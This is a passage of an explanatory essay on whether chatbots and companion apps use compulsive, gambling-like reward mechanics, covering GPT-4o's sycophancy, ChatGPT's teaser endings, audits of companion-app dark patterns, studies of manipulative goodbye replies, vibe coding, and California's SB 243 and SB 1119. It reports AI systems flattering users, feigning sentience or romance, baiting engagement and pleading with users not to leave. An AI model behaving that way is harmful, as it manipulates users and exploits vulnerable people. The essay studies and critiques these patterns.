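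Neither explanation is complete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the version the company restored, known internally as GG, was also too flattering when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI described the thumbs signal as an addition in the April update, so it probably can't explain flattery already present in March. The signal seems to have strengthened a tendency the model already had, perhaps from earlier training on what people preferred.

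The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed early on that A/B tests were responsible for GPT-4o's sycophancy, and called it a "New Coke phenomenon", as Fortune reported. New Coke beat the original recipe in Coca-Cola's taste tests in 1985 but then failed with the public. A sweeter drink can taste better on the first sip but sickly by the end of the can. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots' lead over cold ones shrank within a month. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

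HH praised users freely, as expected of a system trained on immediate reactions. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also found it too eager to keep conversations going, which suggests some use of hooks. Nothing in the accounts of the episode indicates that HH withheld praise to make later praise more exciting.

Some people nevertheless became very fond of GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, it said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people and reported that many of them were protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. This is evidence of strong attachment, and perhaps of wanting, but people also protest when a broadcaster cancels a favourite series. To call it compulsion, we would need to know whether these users had tried to stop and how their use was harming them.

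### Replies that end in teasers

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users began to complain about a more obvious hook. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a reply about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut. The reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" stylists make that could ruin the whole cut, but the user had to send another message to find out what it was. Training a chatbot on conversation length rewards replies like this.

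OpenAI responded within days. In mid-March it updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound. Particle.news reports that OpenAI promised in the release notes that there would be fewer endings such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…". It also reports that some people said they had stopped using ChatGPT because of the teasers. If many did, teasers would be another case in which something that lengthens conversations reduces return visits.

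*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from the same month, argues against the common assumption that the model had learned the habit in reinforcement learning. Its author asked several GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 replies contained a teaser, so the true rate is very likely below 0.7%. The author then asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a varied set of questions, again without a system prompt, and found no teasers in 864 replies.

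The timing also suggests a change to the system prompt. Teasers seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and the author could produce them on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March. Editing the system prompt would be much easier than retraining several models to start using teasers together and then stop together. The author admits that the evidence on when the teasers began is speculative, because it comes from the dates of people's complaints.

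Even if a system prompt triggered the teasers, training may have made the models prone to them. An instruction to suggest a useful next step could produce "Would you like a list of tools?" from one model and a cliffhanger from another, depending on what each had learned. If OpenAI trained its models with a similar system prompt in place, a learned habit might also appear only when that prompt was present. The author accepts that some hidden tendency from reinforcement learning could have made the teasers easy to trigger. To separate these explanations, someone would need to run the early-March ChatGPT system prompt on models from before and after each training stage, which only OpenAI could easily do.

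If the system prompt caused the teasers, they don't fit neatly into any of the three origins. They are closest to a built mechanic, because someone wrote the instructions, but that person may not have known the instructions would produce clickbait.

Some models often make ordinary offers of further help even when no system prompt tells them to. In tests without one, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its replies and GPT-5.4 nano in 57%, compared with 16% to 18% for three Claude models and 6% to 7% for two Gemini models. The habit may come from training on user reactions, but trained annotators may also have preferred replies that end with an offer, and the companies' training methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to reveal the cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 chat model made such offers in only 19% of replies, so not all of the company's models share the habit.

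Users were suspicious of these offers well before the teasers appeared. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people saw endings such as "Would you like me to…" as an attempt to maximise engagement. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics without question, and that its follow-up offers could make the resulting spiral worse. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. These posts describe how the endings feel to people already annoyed or worried by them, but they aren't evidence of why a chatbot produces them.

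A single teaser is just a hook, but a long series of them could amount to something like a variable-ratio schedule if the promised secret were occasionally valuable and usually trite, because the user would never know which one was worth asking for. A researcher could test this by accepting a few hundred of these offers and having people rate the replies.

### Romance and long conversations

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Cases reported in a newspaper can't establish how often such crises happen or what caused them, but the conversations can show what the chatbot was doing.

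*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically and whose conversations showed signs of delusional thinking. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be conscious. The researchers checked a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched those of most human raters about 78% of the time.

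More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or uncritical agreement. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied that they had feelings or consciousness. Flattery this frequent seems more constant than rationed. The messages without it aren't evidence of a reward schedule either, since a plain answer to a factual question usually contains no flattery.

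The study's finding that most resembles a compulsion loop is that conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted conversations more than 50% longer. But these are correlations. Long conversations may become romantic, and people who are falling in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for hours whatever it wrote.

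Users and chatbots also influenced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This could be a learned tactic for keeping people in the conversation, but it could equally be imitation, because the novels and screenplays used to train a model contain many declarations of love answered with another. Soon after its release in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a Times columnist that it loved him, before it could have learned much from its own users' reactions.

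About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but that share doesn't show that the model's training was to blame. The researchers recruited people because they had been harmed, largely during a period when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, so one would expect its share to be large even if it were no worse than its competitors. The logs also contain no comparison with a similar chatbot that hadn't been trained on user reactions.

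An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether a chatbot returns a user's affection, then measuring how long people stay. Kirk and colleagues came fairly close by randomising warmth, but their sessions were short and paid, so they couldn't test how long people would stay. Running the experiment on people as vulnerable as the 19 in this study would be hard to justify.

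### What companies say they train for

Chai and Meta have openly described training or selecting chatbots for engagement. Other companies often say that they don't optimise for time spent on their products, according to the chat-log study. But a company can ignore time spent and still choose whichever version brings the most people back. Chai's experiments show that this can be a different version from the one people spend the most time on.

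OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company aims to help people reach their goals, and that it watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People often do return to a product because it is useful. But HH also brought people back, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, so the company has itself treated return visits as an unreliable sign of usefulness.

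Commercial pressure makes the distinction harder to maintain. In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used it, which he said was controversial among colleagues who cared more about the research. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, he told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A target like this gives every team a reason to prefer changes that bring users back, even if no one trains a model on return visits.

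After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to flattery, which pleases people now but may tire them later. Its safety depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. A chatbot that merely kept people hooked might do badly if OpenAI asked them a month later whether they were glad of the time they had spent. Counting how many were still active after a month would instead reward whatever brought them back, including habits they regretted.

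Training on longer-term outcomes would also remove one of the main obstacles to learning a reward schedule, if developers could connect individual replies to a return visit weeks later. Chai measured retention over thirty days but never trained on it, and Williams and colleagues' training became unstable at ten steps.

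## Game mechanics in companion apps and coding agents

Engineers can build a reward schedule into the app around a chatbot, even if the chatbot hasn't learned one itself. Many companion apps have levels, daily rewards and random prizes like those in *FarmVille*. Other features of AI products resemble game mechanics, perhaps unintentionally.

Most of the examples in this table come from three 2026 publications. *Playing Games with My Heart*, by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin, examines five companion apps in detail. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, by Brigham, Qin and Kohno, looks more briefly at 30. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, lists 37 patterns.

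| Game mechanic | Form in an AI product | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | A relationship level in Replika, Linky or Paradot that unlocks new features | Built |
| Loot boxes | Cards of varying rarity that Linky users draw with in-app currency | Built |
| Log-in rewards and streaks | Replika's rewards for logging in every day for a week | Built |
| Energy meters | ChatGPT's count of the messages left on its better model, with an offer to upgrade | Built |
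| Paid unlocks | Blurred "romantic selfies" from a Replika companion | Built, though a model may write the messages around them |
| Reminders | Notifications that look like messages from a companion | Built, though a model may write the text |
| Random drops | A button that generates another reply | Incidental |
| Random drops | A coding agent that sometimes gets a task right at once | Incidental |
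| Cliffhangers | A companion with "one more thing" to say when the user is leaving | Outsiders can't tell |
| Duties to other players | A companion that pleads with the user to stay | Apparently built in some apps, unclear in others |

No row is marked "learned", because outsiders can rarely compare versions of a chatbot that were trained differently. Flattery is the best-documented learned behaviour, but it is closer to a constant reward than to any of these mechanics.

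### Levels, cards and daily rewards

Brigham and colleagues drew their 30 apps from 489 in Apple's and Google's stores and tried each one in December 2025. Twelve had some kind of level, including seven of the ten most reviewed apps but only five of the other twenty. Levels may help make an app popular, or the makers of popular apps may have more money to spend on features.

Some levels track a user's relationship with one companion. The affection levels of Ani, an anime character in xAI's Grok app, are a well-known example. Rauh and colleagues found that in Replika, Linky and Paradot, a higher level can unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. An app rations affection if it makes a companion warmer only after the user reaches the next level. An engineer can program this with a counter and a threshold, though a chatbot would struggle to learn it from its training signal.

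Linky borrows from gambling most directly. It has a game centre with slot-machine games, and users can spend in-app currency on random cards. Talkie also offers card draws. These card draws are loot boxes inside a chat app, so loot box research probably applies to them better than to a chatbot's varying replies.

Most of the other built-in mechanics involve no luck. Replika users can spend their log-in rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. Six of the apps Brigham and colleagues tried gave in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three gave it for time spent in the app. Anna AI Sweetheart, for instance, gave one gem for every five minutes. Linky displayed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone who came back for the free currency was likely to see the subscription options.

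Engineers may build only part of a mechanic. Joshi and colleagues describe a Replika user who received blurred selfies and couldn't open them. The chatbot then wrote, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." Someone must have built the blur and set the price, but the message could have been scripted or generated by the model.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a person in a romantic relationship with a chatbot who complains that arguments use up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay". The company may limit free messages because every reply costs it money, but the arguments are harder to explain. The company may have wanted them, training may have favoured them because they prolong conversations, or the character may simply have a jealous personality, but the company profits in each case.

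### What the Dublin audit counted

Rauh and colleagues started with more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focused on simulated relationships and let people customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a fixed script in each app and recorded the screen. The researcher signed up, explored the app without paying, then bought some currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also took scripted breaks of 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. At least two people annotated each recording independently and then compared their notes.

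They found 276 dark patterns, which they defined as interfaces that manipulate choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This definition avoids the difficulty Zagal and colleagues created by requiring intent. Of the 276, 87 involved hidden or misleading information, 100 involved the way an app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. The annotators disagreed about only 23, often over where ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

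The total is a weak measure of compulsion. More than half of the patterns in the group about choices were lopsided designs, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X, which may cost people money without making them feel driven to return. Annotators also have more to count in an app with more screens. Two findings are more informative about compulsion loops. Three of the five apps gave daily rewards, and all five encouraged people to return regularly, though some did so only through notifications or a companion that expressed worry about the user's absence.

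The audit also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphism, in which the app presented a character as human. Characters claimed to have emotions, for example, or suggested going out for coffee. The annotators found 67 instances in the interface and 84 in model-generated content, and couldn't classify the other 20. Developers almost certainly built the 67 in the interface, but the 84 could have come from a system prompt, a character's description or the model's training. Even a careful audit of the finished app can therefore identify only about four in ten instances as built by developers.

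*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief by the same team at the AI Accountability Lab, makes the stronger claim that including features with a known record of manipulation is enough to show the designer's intent. That is reasonable for a level meter, which somebody had to draw and program, but much less so for a sentence from a language model. The brief reports that the five apps don't disclose which models they use or whether they train the models themselves. According to its 2023 terms, Replika trained its own models, but by March 2026 the terms referred to models from other companies. Outsiders are unlikely to trace a clingy message to a training signal if they don't know who trained the model.

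Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns from published research on other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots and looked for examples. They did not test a fixed set of apps. Their 37 patterns fall into five groups: exploiting data, misleading people, prolonging engagement, simulating a social bond and pressing people to spend money.

The list is best read as a set of possibilities. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and had not seen a chatbot company demand payment to prevent a loss, such as the deletion of a companion's memories. They put only three patterns in the engagement group: endless prompts to continue, gamification and variable rewards. They accept that a model can produce a dark pattern without anyone intending it, but argue from the differences between platforms that design choices often matter.

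### The button for another reply

Joshi and colleagues' entry on variable rewards is based on the randomness of text generation. The clearest case is the button that generates another reply. They suggest a company could strengthen the effect by making replies more random. If it did so to keep people pressing the button, the mechanic would no longer be incidental. But more randomness would also produce more bad replies, and Chai's retention rose in the versions where people asked for new replies less often.

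The comparison with a slot machine is based mainly on how the button works. Brigham and colleagues mention earlier research that also lists unpredictable replies among chatbots' "addictive patterns", but listing them doesn't show that they are addictive. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the randomness itself makes people press the button more.

A slot machine takes money for every spin, while getting another reply often requires only a few seconds. The user can also improve her odds by editing her message, which a gambler can't do. If the app keeps the earlier replies, she can choose the best one, so each new attempt is worth less than the last.

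If the quality of a reply is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n replies has an average quality of n ÷ (n + 1). A second reply raises the average from 0.50 to 0.67, but a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to 0.91, so someone who wants one good answer soon has little reason to press the regenerate button again. In a game where kills drop gems at random, the next kill is worth as much as the last, as long as the player still wants gems. The regenerate button is more like this game for someone who enjoys reading every new version of a romantic scene.

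People also press "regenerate" to get rid of a reply. One person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that kept saying things like "Don't abandon me". Sometimes the user comforted her and sometimes pressed the button, which brought relief rather than a prize but also felt bad, as if it had erased what she said.

Paid image generation resembles loot boxes more closely. Some companion apps charge in-app currency to generate an image before the user can see the result. Rauh and colleagues found that the images they generated seemed worse than those the apps displayed. The user's written request narrows the possible results, but nobody tells her the odds of getting an image she likes.

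### Staying after goodbye

A companion chatbot's reply to "goodbye" can work like a cliffhanger. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. The conversations were simulated, although the researchers call these "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote four messages as the user, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative.

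Across five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, had none, and including it lowers the overall share to about 31%. Of the manipulative replies, 21% implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, which is about 8% of all replies from the five commercial apps. Joshi and colleagues report the 21% as a share of all replies.

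De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and randomly received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or talk for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with those of the audit.

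| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages after goodbye | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Not applicable | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something to come: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraining the user: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
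| Objecting that it is too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to be neglected: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

The remaining tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies. Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The hint had by far the largest effect, adding about three messages and 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as producing up to 14 times more messages. The increase was more than 14 times the original figure, which made the new total nearly 16 times as large. These multiples are high because the original figure was close to zero.

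Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left the expected enjoyment of continuing at about 57. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. This looks like a brief case of wanting without liking, though people feel something similar when they wait through an advertisement to hear the end of a news story.

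The other tactics often provoked anger, which helped explain why people sent more messages but not why they stayed longer. Some people wrote back to complain or to correct the chatbot, and many others were simply polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, so a company that counted these messages as engagement would be including people who were trying to leave.

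Manipulation can also drive users away. People who read the replies involving restraint, neglect or demands for an answer were more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. The hint had no significant negative effect on any of the measures, so the most effective tactic was also among the safest for the company. However, these people had seen only one exchange in an imaginary app. The complaints about ChatGPT's teasers suggest that a hint that seems harmless once may become irritating when repeated.

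De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Role-play is another possible cause. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a chatbot playing a possessive vampire may grab the user's arm because such characters do that in novels.

These results fit poorly with training that simply rewards longer conversations. We might expect such training to make the hint the most common tactic, since it was the best at keeping people talking. Yet the hint appeared in only about 6% of replies from the commercial apps, less than half as often as the objection that the user was leaving too soon. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among these apps, even though it has selected replies that keep people talking. This evidence is weak, because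 Chai may have changed its methods since 2023 and app users may react differently from paid participants.

Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show what causes the manipulation. Brigham and colleagues found two apps in which trying to leave the chat opened a box with a message from the companion, begging the user to stay and suggesting that leaving would be cruel. The box is part of the interface, so the developers probably wrote these pleas themselves.

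### Coding agents and slot machines

A coding agent is an AI system that plans changes to a program, edits the files and runs the code. The user describes what she wants in ordinary language. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for working this way and forgetting "that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, adopts the programmer Simon Willison's rule that people who have reviewed, tested and understood all the code aren't vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line.

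In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) compares vibe coding to gambling. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a harmful version of flow, the pleasant state of being absorbed in a demanding activity. Thomas thinks something similar may be trapping skilled programmers. Her main example is the developer Armin Ronacher, who lost sleep and spent two months "excessively prompting" Anthropic's Claude. He felt great about many of the tools he built, then realised that he didn't use them or that they didn't work as he had thought.

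Ronacher's account is more worrying than a story about enthusiasm alone because it includes lost sleep and regret. But it is one person's experience with an exciting new tool, and people have also stayed up late for weeks over hobbies such as model railways. The account doesn't show that unpredictable results kept him going.

Some evidence from other developers fits the comparison. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who relied more on AI repeated the same request until something worked, while experienced developers kept control of the design.

 

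A developer who keeps prompting a failing coding agent behaves much like a gambler who keeps pulling the lever, but the developer can learn more from repeated failures. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study based on interviews and online posts, quotes developers who describe flow and joy but also "prompt spirals", in which the agent keeps suggesting the same approach. Ten failures are a good sign that the agent is stuck and that the developer should try something else, whereas ten losses on a slot machine don't help a gambler predict the next spin.

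Schutz and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of eleven student developers, who each spent one 20-minute session working with an agent and another with a chatbot that mostly suggested changes for them to apply themselves. The researchers compared signals from the two sides of the forehead, which gives a rough measure of whether a person feels drawn towards an activity (positive scores) or wants to withdraw from it (negative scores).

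When students used the agent on their own projects, the median score was −0.04, close to neutral, compared with 0.38 for the chatbot. We might expect high scores if using an agent felt like playing a slot machine. Strong reactions in either direction occurred in 5% of the two-second recordings with the agent and 21% with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that students using the chatbot were waiting to see the result of each change they had chosen. If so, handing more of the work to an agent could make coding less like gambling.

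The study is too small to be conclusive. Only three students provided usable recordings of the agent working on their own projects, and no participants played a slot machine for comparison. Students doing a set task for 20 minutes in a laboratory are also unlikely to behave as Ronacher did at three in the morning.

The strongest reply to Thomas is that an agent produces useful work whose quality the developer can check. Slot machine players lose money on average however skilfully they play, but a developer can improve the results by writing clearer instructions, running tests and keeping what works. Skill doesn't rule out compulsion, since poker rewards skill and some people still can't stop playing it. But someone who works late because the software is nearly finished may have a good reason to continue, and finishing it can be a natural place to stop.

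Being able to check the work helps only if people check it. Students in Schutz and colleagues' study read the code in about a third of their rounds of work with the agent and roughly two-thirds with the chatbot. With the agent, they mostly ran the app to see whether it worked, which catches problems like a broken button but can miss a security hole.

Developers can also misjudge how much they are gaining. Schutz and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%, although they thought it had sped them up by 20%. Agents have improved greatly since that trial, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how they affect developers' speed now. The developers' misjudgment matters more here, because a developer who feels productive has little reason to ask whether she should stop.

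Better agents should also be less like slot machines, at least on familiar tasks. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and success counts as 1, each success gives a prediction error of +0.7. At 95%, the error is only +0.05, and the developer is hardly surprised. But people may then attempt harder projects, which would make the results unpredictable again. They may also start more projects than they need, as Ronacher did. He could test every tool he built, but he couldn't learn from the tests whether he would ever use it.

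## How laws define and limit compulsive rewards

A studio can obey a law against loot boxes by deleting them. A law against compulsive rewards in chatbots is harder to write, because the company may not have designed the rewards or know that they exist. Legislators can aim such a law at a feature of the product, the designer's purpose, the training signal or the effect on users. The choice determines whether the law covers reward mechanics that a model learned in training, and what someone would have to prove.

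### Bans and published odds

Belgium's gambling law covers any game in which players stake something and chance at least partly determines whether they win or lose. The prize doesn't have to be worth money, so in 2018 the Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were illegal without a licence. Leon Xiao tested the ban in *Breaking Ban* (2023) and found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold random rewards. The regulator was barely enforcing the law, even though the definition of gambling was clear enough.

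China made publishers disclose the odds of getting each loot box reward. Xiao and three colleagues reported in 2021 that 87 of 91 popular Chinese iPhone games with loot boxes disclosed the odds somewhere. Only five displayed them automatically on the purchase screen, where a buyer would be sure to see them.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact*. The commission alleged the company had misled players about the odds and the real cost of prizes. Under the settlement, the company must disclose its odds and can't sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. The company said many of the allegations were inaccurate, and no court ruled on them. Brazil has since gone further with a law, in effect from March 2026, that bans loot boxes in games likely to attract children.

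These rules suit loot boxes because a loot box has a purchase button and a table of odds in the game's code. A chatbot has no such table for compliments, so its developers could estimate the odds only by counting compliments in its replies, and the estimate would vary with the user and the conversation.

### The clause California dropped

In 2025 California came close to restricting variable-ratio schedules in chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla's Senate Bill 243 dealt with companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response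 rates".

The first phrase closely matches the variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules that Ferster and Skinner studied. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) paraphrases it as a "variable reinforcement schedule". The clause didn't mention intent, so it would have covered schedules that a model learned as well as those that an engineer programmed. A company could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps, but showing that nobody had planned the schedule would not have been enough.

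The wording also covers harmless behaviour. Suppose a companion chatbot helps someone practise Spanish and says "well done" only when she gets a sentence right. She makes mistakes unpredictably, so the praise comes after an inconsistent number of attempts. Read literally, the first part of the clause would have restricted this honest feedback but allowed a chatbot to praise every sentence, right or wrong, because that praise would be consistent. Constant flattery of this kind is the behaviour that chatbots are best known for learning from user reactions.

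The second part might have covered the flattery, but it was so broad that it might also have covered a tutor suggesting another lesson tomorrow. The word "reward" was also a problem because the committee's summary of the bill's definitions doesn't include it, and a user might find a joke, a useful answer or a declaration of love rewarding.

The privacy committee's example was an unsolicited message such as "I miss you". This is a strange example of a reward schedule, because the user has done nothing to earn the message. It works more like a Duolingo reminder, and a company could send it predictably, at six o'clock every evening. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* gives better examples in its account of the dropped clause, such as special messages, memories and storylines.

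The clause was in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in spring 2025, and the California Legislature still listed it among the major provisions of the July version. The 4 September version no longer included it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, and the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains nothing about rewards or engagement. The closest provision requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law also exempts video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or sex.

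The published analyses don't explain why the clause was removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the most direct objection in a letter that appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). The group argued that the clause restricted speech and would therefore face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. The state would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify stopping all users, "especially adults", from experiencing chatbots in this way.

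The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) reports that in July Padilla, too, raised possible constitutional problems with the bill, along with the risk that federal law would override it. But the Judiciary Committee's discussion of free speech focused on a different part of the bill, the duty to report conversations about suicide. In their published objections, the trade groups mainly opposed the definition of a companion chatbot, the audits and the right to sue.

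Even the people most disappointed by the September amendments seem not to have fought for the reward clause. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support for four reasons, which the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) reprints: weaker protections for minors, new exemptions, the loss of independent audits and a delay in reporting. It didn't list the removal of the reward clause. The clause was most likely removed because of fear of a free-speech challenge, but it may also have been easy to give up because nobody was defending it.

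### What the 2026 law covers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 and New York's earlier S-3008C as among the first laws on companion chatbots. California followed SB 243 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It is part of a package that also covers social media, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

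The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) records that during the debate, an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked legislators to ban variable or unpredictable rewards "intended to increase a child user's engagement". Adding the word "intended" would have protected the Spanish tutor, but it would also have let a company escape responsibility for a reward schedule that its model had learned without anyone's knowledge.

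Legislators didn't add that ban. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead lists particular things that companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing to users under 18. Several of them resemble mechanics found in games and companion apps:

| What the chatbot must not do | Related mechanic |
|---|---|
| Discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return frequently | Clingy goodbyes and reminders |
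| Use excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" | Flattery |
| Ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship | Paid unlocks |
| Express romantic interest in the child | Romantic messages that may prolong conversations |

These rules apply however the behaviour arose. If training on user reactions taught a chatbot to beg children to come back, the company would have to take reasonable measures to stop it, just as it would if an employee had written the words. A parent could also recognise most of these behaviours in a single conversation.

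The list is harder to apply to a reward schedule. If a chatbot gives a modest compliment after an unpredictable number of messages, each compliment may be proportionate to its context, and the law's wording on praise doesn't cover timing. A teaser about a haircut mistake might also fall outside the list, unless a court decided that it discouraged the child from taking a break.

Under an earlier draft, a chatbot was "sycophantic" if it told users what they wanted to hear and the main "purpose or effect" was to increase engagement. The word "effect" would have covered flattery a model learned in training, but applying it would have required evidence that the flattery raised engagement, which usually has to come from the company's own data. The draft also banned only flattery likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final wording is easier for an outsider to apply,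 although people will disagree about how much praise something deserves, such as a child's poem.

The default settings may do more against reward schedules than the list does. Unless a parent changes them, they limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day on a company's companion chatbots, and they turn off push notifications. By default, chatbots also can't remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. Without that memory, a chatbot can't deliberately be cool one day and warm the next. It can still praise at random within an hour, and a time limit can work like the water supply in *FarmVille 2*, which cuts a visit short but gives the player a reason to return.

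The law defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. Unlike Zagal and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require intent. The law bans dark patterns only in the interface for the features and controls it requires. For example, a company can't hide the parental settings behind a tiny button, but the ban doesn't cover the conversation itself.

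Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. This timing suits learned mechanics because an update can introduce them, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. However, the only psychological harms companies must assess are severe ones that would be foreseeable in "a reasonable child". Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to mistreat 2% of its simulated users and behave well towards the rest. If a similar tactic worked only on unusually vulnerable children, a company might overlook it or argue that the law didn't cover it.

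Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers many specialist companion apps, including some with levels and daily rewards.

The penalties reflect the difference in blame between built and learned mechanics. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. With 1,000 affected children, the maximum would be $5 million for a company that carelessly let its model learn to plead with them and $15 million for one that deliberately wrote the pleas. A company that discovered a learned behavior and kept it because it helped retention might have to pay the higher rate.

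### Speech that nobody wrote

A compulsive mechanic may be easier to restrict under the US Constitution if a model learned it in training than if a developer built it. The privacy committee's 2026 analysis discusses a suggestion by some legal scholars that free-speech protection should depend on how closely a machine's output follows a person's message. A programmer who scripts "I miss you" has chosen those words, but it is harder to say whose opinion a ban would suppress when a model has learned to write them because they bring people back.

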